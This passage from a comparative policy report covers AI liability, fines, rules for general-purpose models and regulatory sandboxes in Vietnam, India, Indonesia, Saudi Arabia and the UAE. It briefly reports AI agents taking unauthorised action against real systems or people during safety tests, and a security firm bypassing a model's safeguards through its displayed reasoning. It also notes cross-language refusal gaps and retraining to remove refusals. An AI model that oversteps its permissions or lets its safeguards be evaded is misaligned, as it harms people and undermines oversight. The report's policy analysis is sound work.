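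In 2009, however, the UAE set up a nuclear regulator separate from the state company that builds and owns its reactors. It wanted foreign technology and its neighbours' trust, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to keep regulation effectively separate from promotion. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a government that wants a combined AI regulator loses little in its foreign relations by having one.

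Separating accident investigation from regulation would be cheaper than creating a second regulator. In 1974 Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, out of the transport department so that it could criticise the department's regulators. Vietnam already requires companies to report serious AI incidents, and it could send those reports to a small team outside the science ministry that publishes its findings. The team could investigate whether the ministry's fund, its lenient deadlines or its list of high-risk systems had contributed to the incidents.

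## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Of the five countries, only Vietnam has a compensation rule written for AI. Under this rule, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must pay first, even if it did nothing wrong. Victims in India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have to rely on general laws about civil wrongs, consumers and data.

### Article 29 of Vietnam's law

Article 29 of the AI law has five clauses, which in LuatVietnam's translation amount to the following:

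1. Anyone who breaks the law can face administrative sanctions or prosecution, and must compensate for any damage under civil law.
2. If people managed and used a high-risk system according to the rules and it still causes damage, the deployer must compensate the injured person. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider, the developer or another party if an agreement between them provides for it.
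3. The deployer owes nothing under this no-fault rule if the damage came entirely from the injured person's intentional fault. Force majeure and emergencies are also exempt, unless another law provides otherwise.
4. If a third party hacks or hijacks an AI system, that third party must compensate. A deployer or provider that was at fault in letting it happen is jointly liable.
5. The Government sets the details of administrative sanctions.

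Much of this is modeled on Article 601 of Vietnam's 2015 Civil Code, which covers "sources of extreme danger" such as motor vehicles, power lines and explosives. Whoever owns or controls one must pay for the damage it does, even without fault. A November 2025 draft of the AI law put high-risk AI in the same category and made both providers and deployers liable without fault, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The final law dropped the category and the provider's no-fault liability, but its exemptions and hacking rule still follow the Civil Code closely.

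Under the Civil Code, the emergency exemption covers only someone who causes a smaller harm because nothing else will prevent a larger one, like a driver who hits a parked car to avoid a child. A crowded emergency department would not normally qualify. The exemption for the victim's own conduct is also narrow. A patient might lose her claim if she deliberately invented symptoms, but she would not lose all of it for forgetting to mention one.

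The hacking rule is less generous. If criminals tamper with a hospital's treatment robot and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer was careless, the injured patient seems to have a claim only against the criminals, whom the police may never find. The hacking clause looks like a special rule that displaces the no-fault rule, though one could argue that the hospital still owes no-fault compensation.

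Under Vietnam's AI law, liability depends on fault for most AI systems, but compensation can be due even when nobody was at fault if the system is one of the 46 on the high-risk list. Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's new AI law balances innovation push with tight state control* quotes Rohit Kumar, the chief executive of a compliance company, as describing the approach as fault-based, which is correct only for systems that are not on the list. A company can sometimes keep its system off the list. For example, a bank that does so by having an officer approve each loan also avoids the duty to compensate customers when nobody was at fault.

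The no-fault rule is also written for cases where everyone followed the regulations. If the robot's manufacturer secretly skipped its risk checks, the hospital could argue that the robot was not managed according to the rules, that only the general clause on violations applies, and that the patient should sue the manufacturer abroad. The wording doesn't rule out this argument, but a judge would probably reject it, since it would leave the patient worse off because somebody broke the law.

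### Who bears a loss of 2 billion dong

Suppose a foreign company's triage software ranks a woman's heart attack as non-urgent at a Hanoi hospital. She survives with permanent heart damage, and a court values her loss at 2 billion dong (about $76,000). The software is not currently on Vietnam's high-risk list, but suppose the Prime Minister has added it and everyone followed the rules.

The table shows who ends up bearing the loss under different rules, in millions of dong:

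| Rule | Patient | Hospital | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's no-fault rule, contract without a recourse clause | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Vietnam's no-fault rule, contract with full recourse | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Vietnam's no-fault rule, recourse capped at 500 million | 0 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Ordinary negligence, nobody careless | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, software defective | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
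| EU Product Liability Directive, software not defective | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The capped contract is probably the most realistic of the three Vietnamese cases. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to the fees the customer has paid, and a hospital buying a standard product may have little chance of getting the limit removed. Without a recourse clause, the hospital could still sue for breach of contract, but only if the software failed to do what the contract promised. The supplier would have a good defence if it never promised that the software would catch every heart attack.

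Under ordinary negligence, the patient gets nothing unless someone was careless. If the hospital ignored warnings that the software was failing, the hospital pays. If the company never tested the software on women, the company pays, provided the patient can prove it and collect the money abroad. This is roughly her position in Vietnam today, because the software is not in fact on the list. The Civil Code helps her a little, since it doesn't require her to prove fault. She must still show that a wrongful act caused her injury, and a hospital that followed every procedure has a strong defense. She could also try Vietnam's consumer law, which makes businesses liable for defective products even when they were not at fault, but it is unclear whether software that a hospital bought counts as a product supplied to its patient.

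The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, they can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A contract cannot remove this right. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

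She still has to prove a defect, though, which is difficult with AI. Software that misses 1 heart attack in 200 might be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, especially if nurses working alone miss more. A patient whose heart attack it missed would then get nothing from the manufacturer. Under Vietnam's rule, she would be compensated without any argument about whether the error rate was acceptable. The Vietnamese rule is therefore better for the patient when a defect is hard to prove, while the European rule is better at making the company that built the software pay.

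### What the rule does to incentives

Liability is meant to reduce accidents as well as compensate victims. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. For many AI failures that is the developer, since a user such as a hospital cannot retrain the model.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage software, and it seriously harms one patient per hospital every ten years. At 2 billion dong a patient, the harm costs 20 billion dong a year. The company could halve these errors by retraining the model on more cases of heart attacks in women, which would cost 3 billion dong a year and save 10 billion. Without recourse clauses, the company would pay for the retraining and save nothing in compensation. Each hospital would save 100 million dong a year, but none of them can retrain the model.

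The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that the initial legal rule would not affect efficiency if people could bargain freely. The hospitals would pool their money and offer the company perhaps 5 billion dong, and everyone would gain. In practice, 100 hospitals would struggle to organise this, and they may not know how often the software fails. A large bank can negotiate a recourse clause, while a district clinic accepts the standard contract. Foreign developers are therefore shielded unless their buyers have bargaining power, and small Vietnamese deployers bear more of the cost than large ones.

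*Companies developing and using AI in Vietnam*, from the legal publisher Conventus Law, warns that many companies still think only the model's developer is legally responsible. Product liability usually lets the victim go past the user and claim from the manufacturer, but Vietnam left out that step. Another Conventus Law commentary is therefore not quite right to liken the rule to "familiar product-liability and consumer-protection logic", in which the party closest to the harm pays first.

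The rule gives the hospital a useful incentive to compare products before buying, train its nurses to override a doubtful ranking, and stop using the software after a string of errors. But the hospital may also respond badly, for example by avoiding software that would have saved more patients than it harmed.

The best argument for the rule is that it gives victims a defendant they can reach. A patient in Hanoi can sue a Hanoi hospital in a local court, in her own language, without explaining how the software works. Winning against a company in another country could take years, and a foreign court might not enforce the judgment. Someone with a damaged heart needs the money sooner. The hospital can then pursue the company, which leaves the complicated dispute to two organisations with lawyers.

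That argument justifies making the deployer liable but not releasing the provider. The November draft made both liable, so the patient could have sued the local hospital and the developer would still have had a reason to fix the model. Vietnam could also keep the present rule and give every deployer a right of recourse that contracts cannot remove. Foreign providers of high-risk systems already need a legal contact point in the country, so hospitals would have somewhere to send the claim.

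### Insurance

Article 14 encourages providers and deployers of high-risk systems to take out civil liability insurance or otherwise guarantee compensation. The October draft would have required them to do so. Making this optional leaves patients of small institutions at risk of not being compensated in full. A patient who wins a judgment of 2 billion dong against an uninsured clinic with 300 million in the bank would recover only a small part of it.

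Insurers would have trouble pricing the risk at first. In the example, each hospital's expected loss is 200 million dong a year, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its costs. But the example assumes a known rate of harm, and nobody has such figures for new medical AI. Insurers could get them from the incident reports that companies now file with the science ministry, if the ministry shared the reports. Compulsory cover has a precedent in Vietnam, where owners of motor vehicles must already carry liability insurance. That helps the victims of driverless cars, which are on the high-risk list. Article 29 does not apply to a family that owns one for private use, because the family is not a deployer, but the Civil Code's rule on dangerous sources still makes the family liable.

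### Vietnam's missing penalty decree

Compensation depends on a victim suing. A government can fine a company that has not yet harmed anyone, but Vietnam does not appear to have issued the decree that would set fines for breaking its AI law. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* explained in 2025 that the Government would need such a decree before it could enforce the fines.

According to VietNamNet, the November draft capped administrative fines at 2 billion dong for organisations and 1 billion for individuals, with fines of up to 2 percent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations and up to 2 percent of global revenue for repeated ones. Article 29 contains none of these figures. The Government may find it hard to bring back the percentages by decree, because Vietnam's general law on administrative penalties mostly sets fixed maximum sums for each field.

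The Government has issued three related decrees since August. The closest is Decree 401, dated 4 November, which covers the digital technology industry and takes effect on 22 December. Its ceilings are 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (about $7,600) for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Thái Hà (2026), in *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định*, sets out the fines for organisations:

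| Violation | Fine in millions of dong |
|---|---|
| Failing to supply or update information in the industry database | 10 to 60 |
| Unlawfully obstructing research or production, or helping others commit prohibited acts | 90 to 140 |
| Using digital products or services to commit prohibited acts | 140 to 170 |
| Abusing the industry to harm national interests or people's rights, or with direct effects on life and health | 170 to 200 |
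| Lying to obtain incentives for a large AI data centre or a major digital product | 150 to 200 |

An AI company that deliberately endangered people might fall under the fourth of these, but none of them covers a company that wrongly classified its software as low-risk or skipped a conformity assessment. The fines are also small. Decree 401 allows at most 200 million dong, both for cheating the state out of a subsidy and for endangering lives. Under the draft AI law, a company with revenue of 5 trillion dong could have faced a fine of 100 billion dong, 500 times as much.

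Decree 415, issued in November, covers science and technology. It penalises companies that break the rules of supervised trials, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). Báo Đầu Tư's *Thử nghiệm công nghệ mới gây hậu quả nghiêm trọng* (2026) puts the fine at up to 100 million dong where a trial of new technology has serious consequences. The AI law places its sandboxes under the legislation on science and innovation, so these fines probably apply to AI trials too. A hospital testing the triage software in a sandbox could then face a fine that a hospital using it normally would not.

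The third decree is the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), signed on 19 August. While it was still a draft, the Ministry of Public Security proposed tougher measures against false images and stories made with AI, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The data protection law behind this decree sets high maximum fines, including 5 percent of the previous year's revenue for unlawful transfers of personal data abroad. An AI company in Vietnam therefore risks a far larger fine for unlawfully transferring a patient's records abroad than for failing to check whether its software can read them.

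In Vietnam, a doctor or nurse who breaks the rules on medical treatment and causes a death can go to prison. Prosecutors can charge a company only with crimes on a fixed list, most of them economic or environmental, so medical staff are more exposed to prosecution than the company that trained the AI model.

### Claims against hospitals and suppliers in the other four countries

If the same woman were injured in Jakarta, Delhi, Riyadh or Dubai, she would have to bring her case under laws written for other purposes.

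Indonesia probably offers the injured patient the most protection on paper. Its 1999 consumer protection law makes businesses compensate people for harm from their goods and services unless they prove they were not at fault. An importer is liable as if it were the manufacturer when no agent or representative of the foreign producer handled the import. Standard contract terms that shift a business's responsibility to the consumer are void. These rules come close to solving the problem of the foreign developer, at least if a court accepts that the hospital's patient is also a consumer of the software.

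Indonesia's consumer protection law gives a business seven days after the transaction to pay compensation. This deadline suits harm that appears quickly, such as illness from spoiled food, better than a heart condition that doctors discover months later. The country's law on electronic information and transactions also requires operators of electronic systems to run them reliably and securely, and holds them responsible unless the cause was force majeure or the user's own mistake. It also regulates "electronic agents", which are automated programs that act on someone's behalf. Lawyers can argue that AI belongs in that category, but the category was meant for automated transactions, and a program that ranks patients does not carry out transactions.

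India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets consumers claim compensation from the manufacturer for a defective design, generally without proving negligence. Its definition of a product assumes something a seller can deliver, so it is uncertain whether software running on a company's own servers qualifies. The Act also leaves out many of the poorest patients because it does not cover free services, which the Supreme Court held in 1995 excludes hospitals that treat everybody for free. A patient injured in one of these hospitals would have to sue for negligence in the ordinary courts, which can take many years.

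India's AI guidelines recommend a graded liability system, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and whether it took due care. If Parliament adopted this, the developer of the triage software could be liable for its training data and the hospital for how nurses used the rankings. This matches responsibility to control much better than Vietnam's rule, but it makes the patient's claim depend again on someone having been careless. A company that tested thoroughly and kept good records might owe little for an error its tests could not have caught, and the patient would bear the rest of the loss. The two ideas would work well together if the law first guaranteed the patient compensation and then used the grades to divide the cost among the companies.

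The Gulf states rely on civil codes. Saudi Arabia's Civil Transactions Law, in force since December 2023, requires anyone whose fault harms another person to compensate them. Under a stricter rule, people in charge of things that need special care to prevent damage must pay unless they prove that the cause was beyond their control. A court could easily apply that rule to a hospital's treatment robot, but it is harder to describe software on a distant server as being in the hospital's charge.

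The Saudi data protection law gives people a separate right to compensation for material or moral harm, but only if someone broke that law, and a wrong ranking does not in itself break it. The law requires organisations to take adequate steps to check that personal data are accurate and up to date, so a patient might succeed if the software had relied on somebody else's blood pressure. If the data were right and the model was wrong, the patient would have no claim under this law.

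The UAE's Civil Transactions Law of 2025, which replaced the 1985 civil code, took effect in June 2026 and appears to have no separate regime for AI. UAE civil law has traditionally required wrongful conduct for indirect harm but not for direct harm. Triage software harms a patient only through the staff who act on its ranking, so a judge might well call the harm indirect. The patient would then need to show that the company or the hospital did something wrong. The new law does help the seriously injured and bereaved families, since courts can award further compensation where blood money, the fixed sum due for a death, or its equivalent for an injury does not cover the loss.

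Insurance is stronger in the Gulf than in Vietnam. The UAE forbids health professionals to practise without malpractice cover, and Saudi Arabia requires it of doctors and dentists. An injured patient therefore has a good chance of collecting whatever a court awards. But these policies cover medical errors, so an insurer might refuse to pay if the doctor acted reasonably and the software was wrong.

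### Fines and prison terms elsewhere

The heaviest penalties that an AI company is likely to meet in these countries come from data protection laws:

| Country | Fines on companies under data protection law | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| India | Up to 2.5 billion rupees (more than $25 million) for poor data security | None under the data protection act |
| Indonesia | Up to 2 percent of annual revenue | Up to six years, for falsifying personal data |
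| Saudi Arabia | Up to SAR 5 million, doubled for repeat violations | Up to two years, for disclosing sensitive data to harm someone or for gain |
| UAE | Amounts left to a Cabinet decision | At least six months for misusing medical records, under a separate health law |

Fines do not compensate the people harmed, and in India they go to the government. India's data protection act of 2023 raises the possible penalty, but it also deletes an older provision that let people, such as victims of a data leak, claim compensation from companies that had handled their sensitive data carelessly.

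General criminal law covers deaths, but it too mostly reaches the people treating the patient. An Indian doctor whose negligence causes a death faces up to two years in prison, although the Supreme Court has required gross negligence for such prosecutions since 2005. If a patient dies because a doctor followed a wrong ranking, prosecutors can examine the doctor's decision, the patient's file and the hospital's procedures. To charge someone at the developer, they would have to show that a particular person was grossly careless in work on a model that many people built, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

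## Rules for general-purpose models and severe risks

Most AI rules in the five countries apply to particular uses, such as grading pupils or approving loans. But some of the worst dangers come from the underlying model, regardless of how it is used. A general-purpose model may help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or it may act in ways that its operators cannot stop.

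### Why rules for uses miss some dangers

Suppose the company behind the Hanoi triage software built it on a foreign developer's language model. An inspector could check whether the software ranks heart attacks correctly, but would have no reason to ask whether the model could also guide someone through growing a dangerous pathogen. A person who wanted that help could seek it through a homework app built on the same model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such capabilities arise in training and pass into every product built on the model, but aren't apparent from any single product. Each company can add filters to its own app, but few have the expertise to look for dangerous capabilities.

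Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A law on hospital or bank software would not have covered those tests.

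Vietnam's Decree 142 covers a model only as a component of a system, according to the Vietnamese news site Index.vn. A laboratory in Hanoi that put a powerful model online for anyone to download, without building a product on it, would therefore have nothing to classify. The final AI law also dropped the draft's extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across a whole sector or society. The law still bans some harmful uses, but these bans help only after somebody has misused the model.

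### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own. The sample includes India and the UAE but not Vietnam, Saudi Arabia or Indonesia. The other eighteen are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UK.

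The researchers asked four questions about each jurisdiction:

1. Does anyone have to look for systemic risks?
2. Does anyone have to test a model, or check what its developer claims about it?
3. Which uses or capabilities are off limits, and who would notice a breach?
4. Does anyone have to report a serious incident?

A law, guideline or strategy counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at the risks of such models. Any rule on loss of control, or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, counted automatically. For each relevant section, the researchers copied the text and recorded who had the duty, how firmly the text expressed it and whether the document was legally binding. They recorded the last two separately because a guideline can use the word "must" without binding anyone. When a full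 search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. An AI model proposed the codes for most records, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The analysis covers 382 provisions from 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four questions, so governments largely agree on which topics to cover. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

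| Area | All twenty jurisdictions | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the result to an authority | One provision, for a single sector | Two provisions, neither binding |
| Testing and verification | 136 provisions, six of them binding | Published methods that no developer has to use | 15 provisions, from the central bank, ethics principles and a Dubai free zone |
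| Prohibitions | 127, of which 90 target a use and 24 a capability | Three target a capability | 19, of which ten target a capability |
| Serious incident reporting | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Five, none of which binds a model's developer | None |

The second row matters most for severe risks because testing can find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. But 90 of the 136 provisions that call for tests provide for self-assessment. Only two provisions in the whole sample, one from the EU and one from the UK, call for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the key question for weapons.

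The researchers write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their detailed findings they list two binding duties on developers: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The abstract is probably more accurate, since Article 30 mainly asks companies to try to have high-impact AI checked or certified.

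South Korea requires developers of very powerful models to manage risks. A model must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and must meet two other conditions. Few models may qualify, but the law shows that one of the classic developmental states can write binding rules for models.

India's 20 provisions come from nine documents, of which only the rules on synthetic media are binding. Those rules place a reporting duty on platforms. The national computer emergency team also expects reports of AI-assisted attacks within six hours. India's guidelines call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. They are among the few documents in the sample to mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, but developers don't have to run that test.

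The UAE has 32 provisions, more than India, and some address the gravest risks directly. Its ethics principles state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, and Emirati documents contain nearly three quarters of the sample's prohibitions on loss of control. But only two provisions are binding, both in the data protection regulations of Dubai's financial free zone. The central bank's guidance is not binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. It asks banks to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues list the new federal AI authority as one of only four purpose-built AI bodies with enforcement powers, although lawyers in the UAE are less certain that those powers reach private companies.

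These counts measure how much a government has written, not how strict it is. The UAE has twice as many provisions as South Korea but far weaker law. The researchers examined texts, not practice, and left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary promises. They also drew their four areas largely from EU, G7 and OECD texts, which partly explains why the EU covers them best.

Schwab and colleagues left out Vietnam, which affects their finding that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Vietnam's law has required providers of AI systems to report such incidents since March 2026, though the duty probably would not apply to a laboratory that only published a model.

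### India's AI Safety Institute

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. India's AI Safety Institute, for example, has no enforcement powers. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the government announced it in January 2025 as a "hub and spoke" network, with universities and companies taking on projects for a small centre under the national AI programme.

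The best evidence of its work is five projects that a committee chose from more than 400 proposals. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced them that October. Three of them detect deepfakes, which is useful because the country has a serious deepfake problem. New Kerala's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI with Deepfake Detection and Bias Mitigation* describes the other two as a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture and a security-testing tool called Anvil. Anvil comes closest to testing for severe risks, but it looks for weaknesses that attackers could exploit in an AI system rather than measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

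The institute has had little public presence since. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described its work in March 2026 only in general terms, as building safety, security and trust. On 1 October, 20 months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), which suggests that the existing institute was not visibly testing models.

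Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that incidents involving AI agents had renewed India's debate over binding oversight and independent testing. The government's overdue consultation paper would be an obvious place to propose both.

### Promises made in Seoul and New Delhi

Some developers have promised to test for severe risks without any law requiring it. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two were from Abu Dhabi: G42, an AI company with close ties to the ruling family, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-funded research centre that makes the Falcon models. Each signatory promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or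 deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

In February 2025, G42 published a framework with thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyberattacks, but initially none for loss of human control. TII also promised to publish a framework, but when METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published frameworks in March 2025, it found twelve, none of them from TII. The commitments give nobody the power to penalise a signatory that misses the deadline.

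India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI and encouraged voluntary sharing of safety tools and benchmarks. Several developers also promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Better language testing could make models safer, because some models refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. But the New Delhi promises are less demanding than the Seoul commitments, because they include no threshold at which a developer must stop.

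### Who tests the models that states pay for

Several of the five governments fund models themselves, and nobody else is likely to regulate those models. Abu Dhabi funds Falcon. SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, writes the country's AI rules and also developed its best-known model, the Arabic model ALLaM. Vietnam put a Vietnamese language model on its list of strategic technologies in 2025.

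India has spread its money widely. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* counts 20 proposals for Indian models under the national programme, three of which had led to public launches by February 2026. The largest grant, 988 crore rupees ($112 million), went to a consortium led by IIT Bombay (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*). The programme released two more models in November (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026)).

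No AI law in these four countries requires an independent body to test general-purpose models for severe risks before release. Developers decide what to test and what to publish, and the published results tend to measure how a model responds to harmful requests.

G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025. In the developers' own tests, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for refusing high-risk requests, 0.72 for resisting attempts to trick it, and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. Within hours of the release, a security company reported bypassing the safeguards by studying the reasoning the model displayed. The developers deserve credit for publishing a weak score, but a refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger of a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

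Outside testing of ALLaM has been modest. In 2025 the researcher Omer Nacar tested the version behind HUMAIN's public chat service and reported an average score of 4.54 out of 5 on safety prompts. The test used only 23 prompts, run five times each, with three other AI models as judges. This is enough to show that the model usually declines plainly harmful requests in Arabic, but not whether it could help an expert attacker.

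Many state-backed models are probably too weak to be dangerous, and for those models these gaps matter little. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) reports that only two of the 257 models on sale worldwide in August came from India, and describes Indian AI as the weakest as well as the cheapest. Almost all AI work in India runs on American and Chinese models.

But a laboratory can release a powerful model without training one itself. The first K2 Think was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. If such a system's weights are public, a small state-funded team could adapt it and release the result under a national brand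 with most of the original's dangerous capabilities intact.

### Should countries without frontier developers regulate models?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He advises them to concentrate instead on how people deploy AI at home and on defences against misuse. This advice points towards regulating only use, though he does not go that far.

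Part of his argument is that if a rule became a real burden, a developer could ask the US government to press for its removal, and few countries could withstand the dispute. He thinks rules that change foreign companies' behaviour work best when officials settle them before politicians take notice, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. He adds that trying to impose such rules does harm, because it uses a country's limited influence on a global cause and leads Americans to see AI safety as a foreign project.

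His argument has become stronger since he made it in January 2026. In July, Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* described how Anthropic's first list of organisations with access to its Mythos model included no foreign firms or governments, and how the US government later used export controls to cut off access to another Anthropic model worldwide. These episodes strengthen the motive that governments dependent on foreign AI already had to keep their rules light. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) therefore advise middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments.

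Countries that do not regulate models may also benefit from the EU's rules, because a developer that makes its model safer to satisfy the EU will often sell the same model in India. Schwab and colleagues note the counterargument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply the full safety documentation only to European customers.

In their response to Leicht, Schwab and colleagues partly agree with him. Most of the rules in their sample apply to how AI is used, in fields such as banking, government purchasing and online platforms, so they conclude that these countries have already made the change he recommends. They suggest treating this as a deliberate design rather than a failure to regulate models. They also think governments can do more without an international agreement, above all by attaching consequences to their evaluation bodies' findings.

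This reply shows that regulating use is common, but not that it protects anyone from a model that helps to make weapons. Leicht's idea of building defences is more useful against that danger than rules on use. A government could, for example, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, whichever model a customer had used.

Both sides also allow for a modest demand on foreign developers. Japan's government asks its suppliers for evidence of testing when it buys generative AI, and Leicht distinguishes such conditions from rules that favour domestic companies. If Vietnam's health ministry asked for the same evidence before public hospitals bought triage software, the supplier would have to get it from the model's developer. A large developer has usually done such tests already, so providing the evidence would take little work, though a ministry with few specialists might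 struggle to evaluate it.

Leicht's objections are much weaker when a government pays for the model itself. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, so the five governments are unlikely to build one alone. But they can set conditions on the models they fund, and Washington has little reason to object. India could require independent tests for biological and cyber risks before it pays the next instalment of a grant, and Abu Dhabi could do the same for Falcon. Learning to run such tests would also better prepare a government for a foreign frontier developer setting up in its country.

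## Exemptions, sandboxes and data centres under foreign law

Governments that want to attract AI companies can also offer them relief from domestic rules. Vietnam may waive some duties for a company whose product does well in a supervised trial. The UAE's Cabinet can license projects that existing law would block, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a law for data centres that would operate under foreign law. Such relief can be sensible, for example when traffic laws written for human drivers would block a safe driverless car. But it also changes which officials can see a dangerous system, and may sometimes leave nobody well placed to see it.

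### Vietnam's sandbox

Vietnam's regulatory sandbox relaxes rules during a trial. Article 21 of the AI law, in LuatVietnam's translation, also lets officials use the results to recognise a system's conformity assessment, or to reduce, adjust or remove the provider's duties under the law.

A hospital treatment robot, for example, needs outside certification. If its maker ran a successful trial in five hospitals, officials could accept the results in place of the certificate. That would help if no certification body were ready to certify the robot. But Article 13 requires certification bodies to be independent, while Article 21 lets a state authority that may also be promoting the product decide whether to accept the trial results.

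Small trials are weak evidence about rare errors. If triage software misses 1 heart attack in 200, a trial that includes 100 heart attack patients has about a 61 percent chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of recording no misses. The trial would need about 600 such patients to have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one miss. A few months without a recorded miss in one hospital therefore can't justify dropping the duty to monitor the software after launch.

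Article 21 does not name the supervising authority. That authority handles applications through a fast-track procedure, watches the trial, and decides whether to suspend or end it when risks threaten safety, security or people's rights. No event, including a death, stops a trial automatically. In large drug trials, researchers usually set stopping rules in advance, and an independent committee sees the results as they come in. Vietnam could require the same for AI trials in hospitals, so that officials would not have to wait until a patient had died to decide how many deaths should end a trial.

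Article 21 also sets no maximum length for a trial and lists no duties that officials are barred from waiving. Vietnam's sandbox for financial technology, which opened in July 2025 and covers services including credit scoring, limits trials to two years, although the central bank can extend them. The EU AI Act offers companies less relief. A company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith escapes fines and can use the final report as evidence in its conformity assessment, but it remains liable for harm and must meet the Act's requirements when it launches its system.

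A waiver in Vietnam probably would not remove the deployer's no-fault liability, because the injured person has a right to compensation, which is not a "compliance obligation". The Government could easily clarify this.

The supervising authority should see most of what happens in a trial, but others may not. The AI portal must publish conformity assessment results and violations, but Article 8 does not mention trial results. A hospital in Da Nang might buy the robot without learning that a trial in Hanoi ended early. If the maker is South Korean, its home regulator might not find out either. Publishing a short report on every trial, including failed ones, and listing any duties that officials waived would solve most of this at little cost.

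### What sandboxes achieve

The best evidence that sandboxes help companies comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016 and selects the firms that may join. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that entered with similar firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by half. The study uses differences in when firms entered to help separate the effect of the sandbox from the regulator's skill in picking good firms, though probably not completely. The gain seems to come largely from reassuring investors that a regulator has looked at a firm they know little about.

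That evidence is of little use for judging safety. The British regulator reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms in its first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch, but a high launch rate can result from good products or lenient supervision. To measure safety, researchers would have to compare the harm done by products that went through a sandbox with the harm done by similar products that did not. Hardly any such evidence exists for AI, and Vietnam's mechanism is too new to have produced any.

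A sandbox could still plausibly make products safer. Article 25 of Vietnam's law gives participants technical advice, risk assessment and safety testing, which a small startup might otherwise skip. However, the reassurance that attracts investors can also mislead hospitals if they treat a product's participation in a trial as proof of quality.

### The UAE's temporary licences

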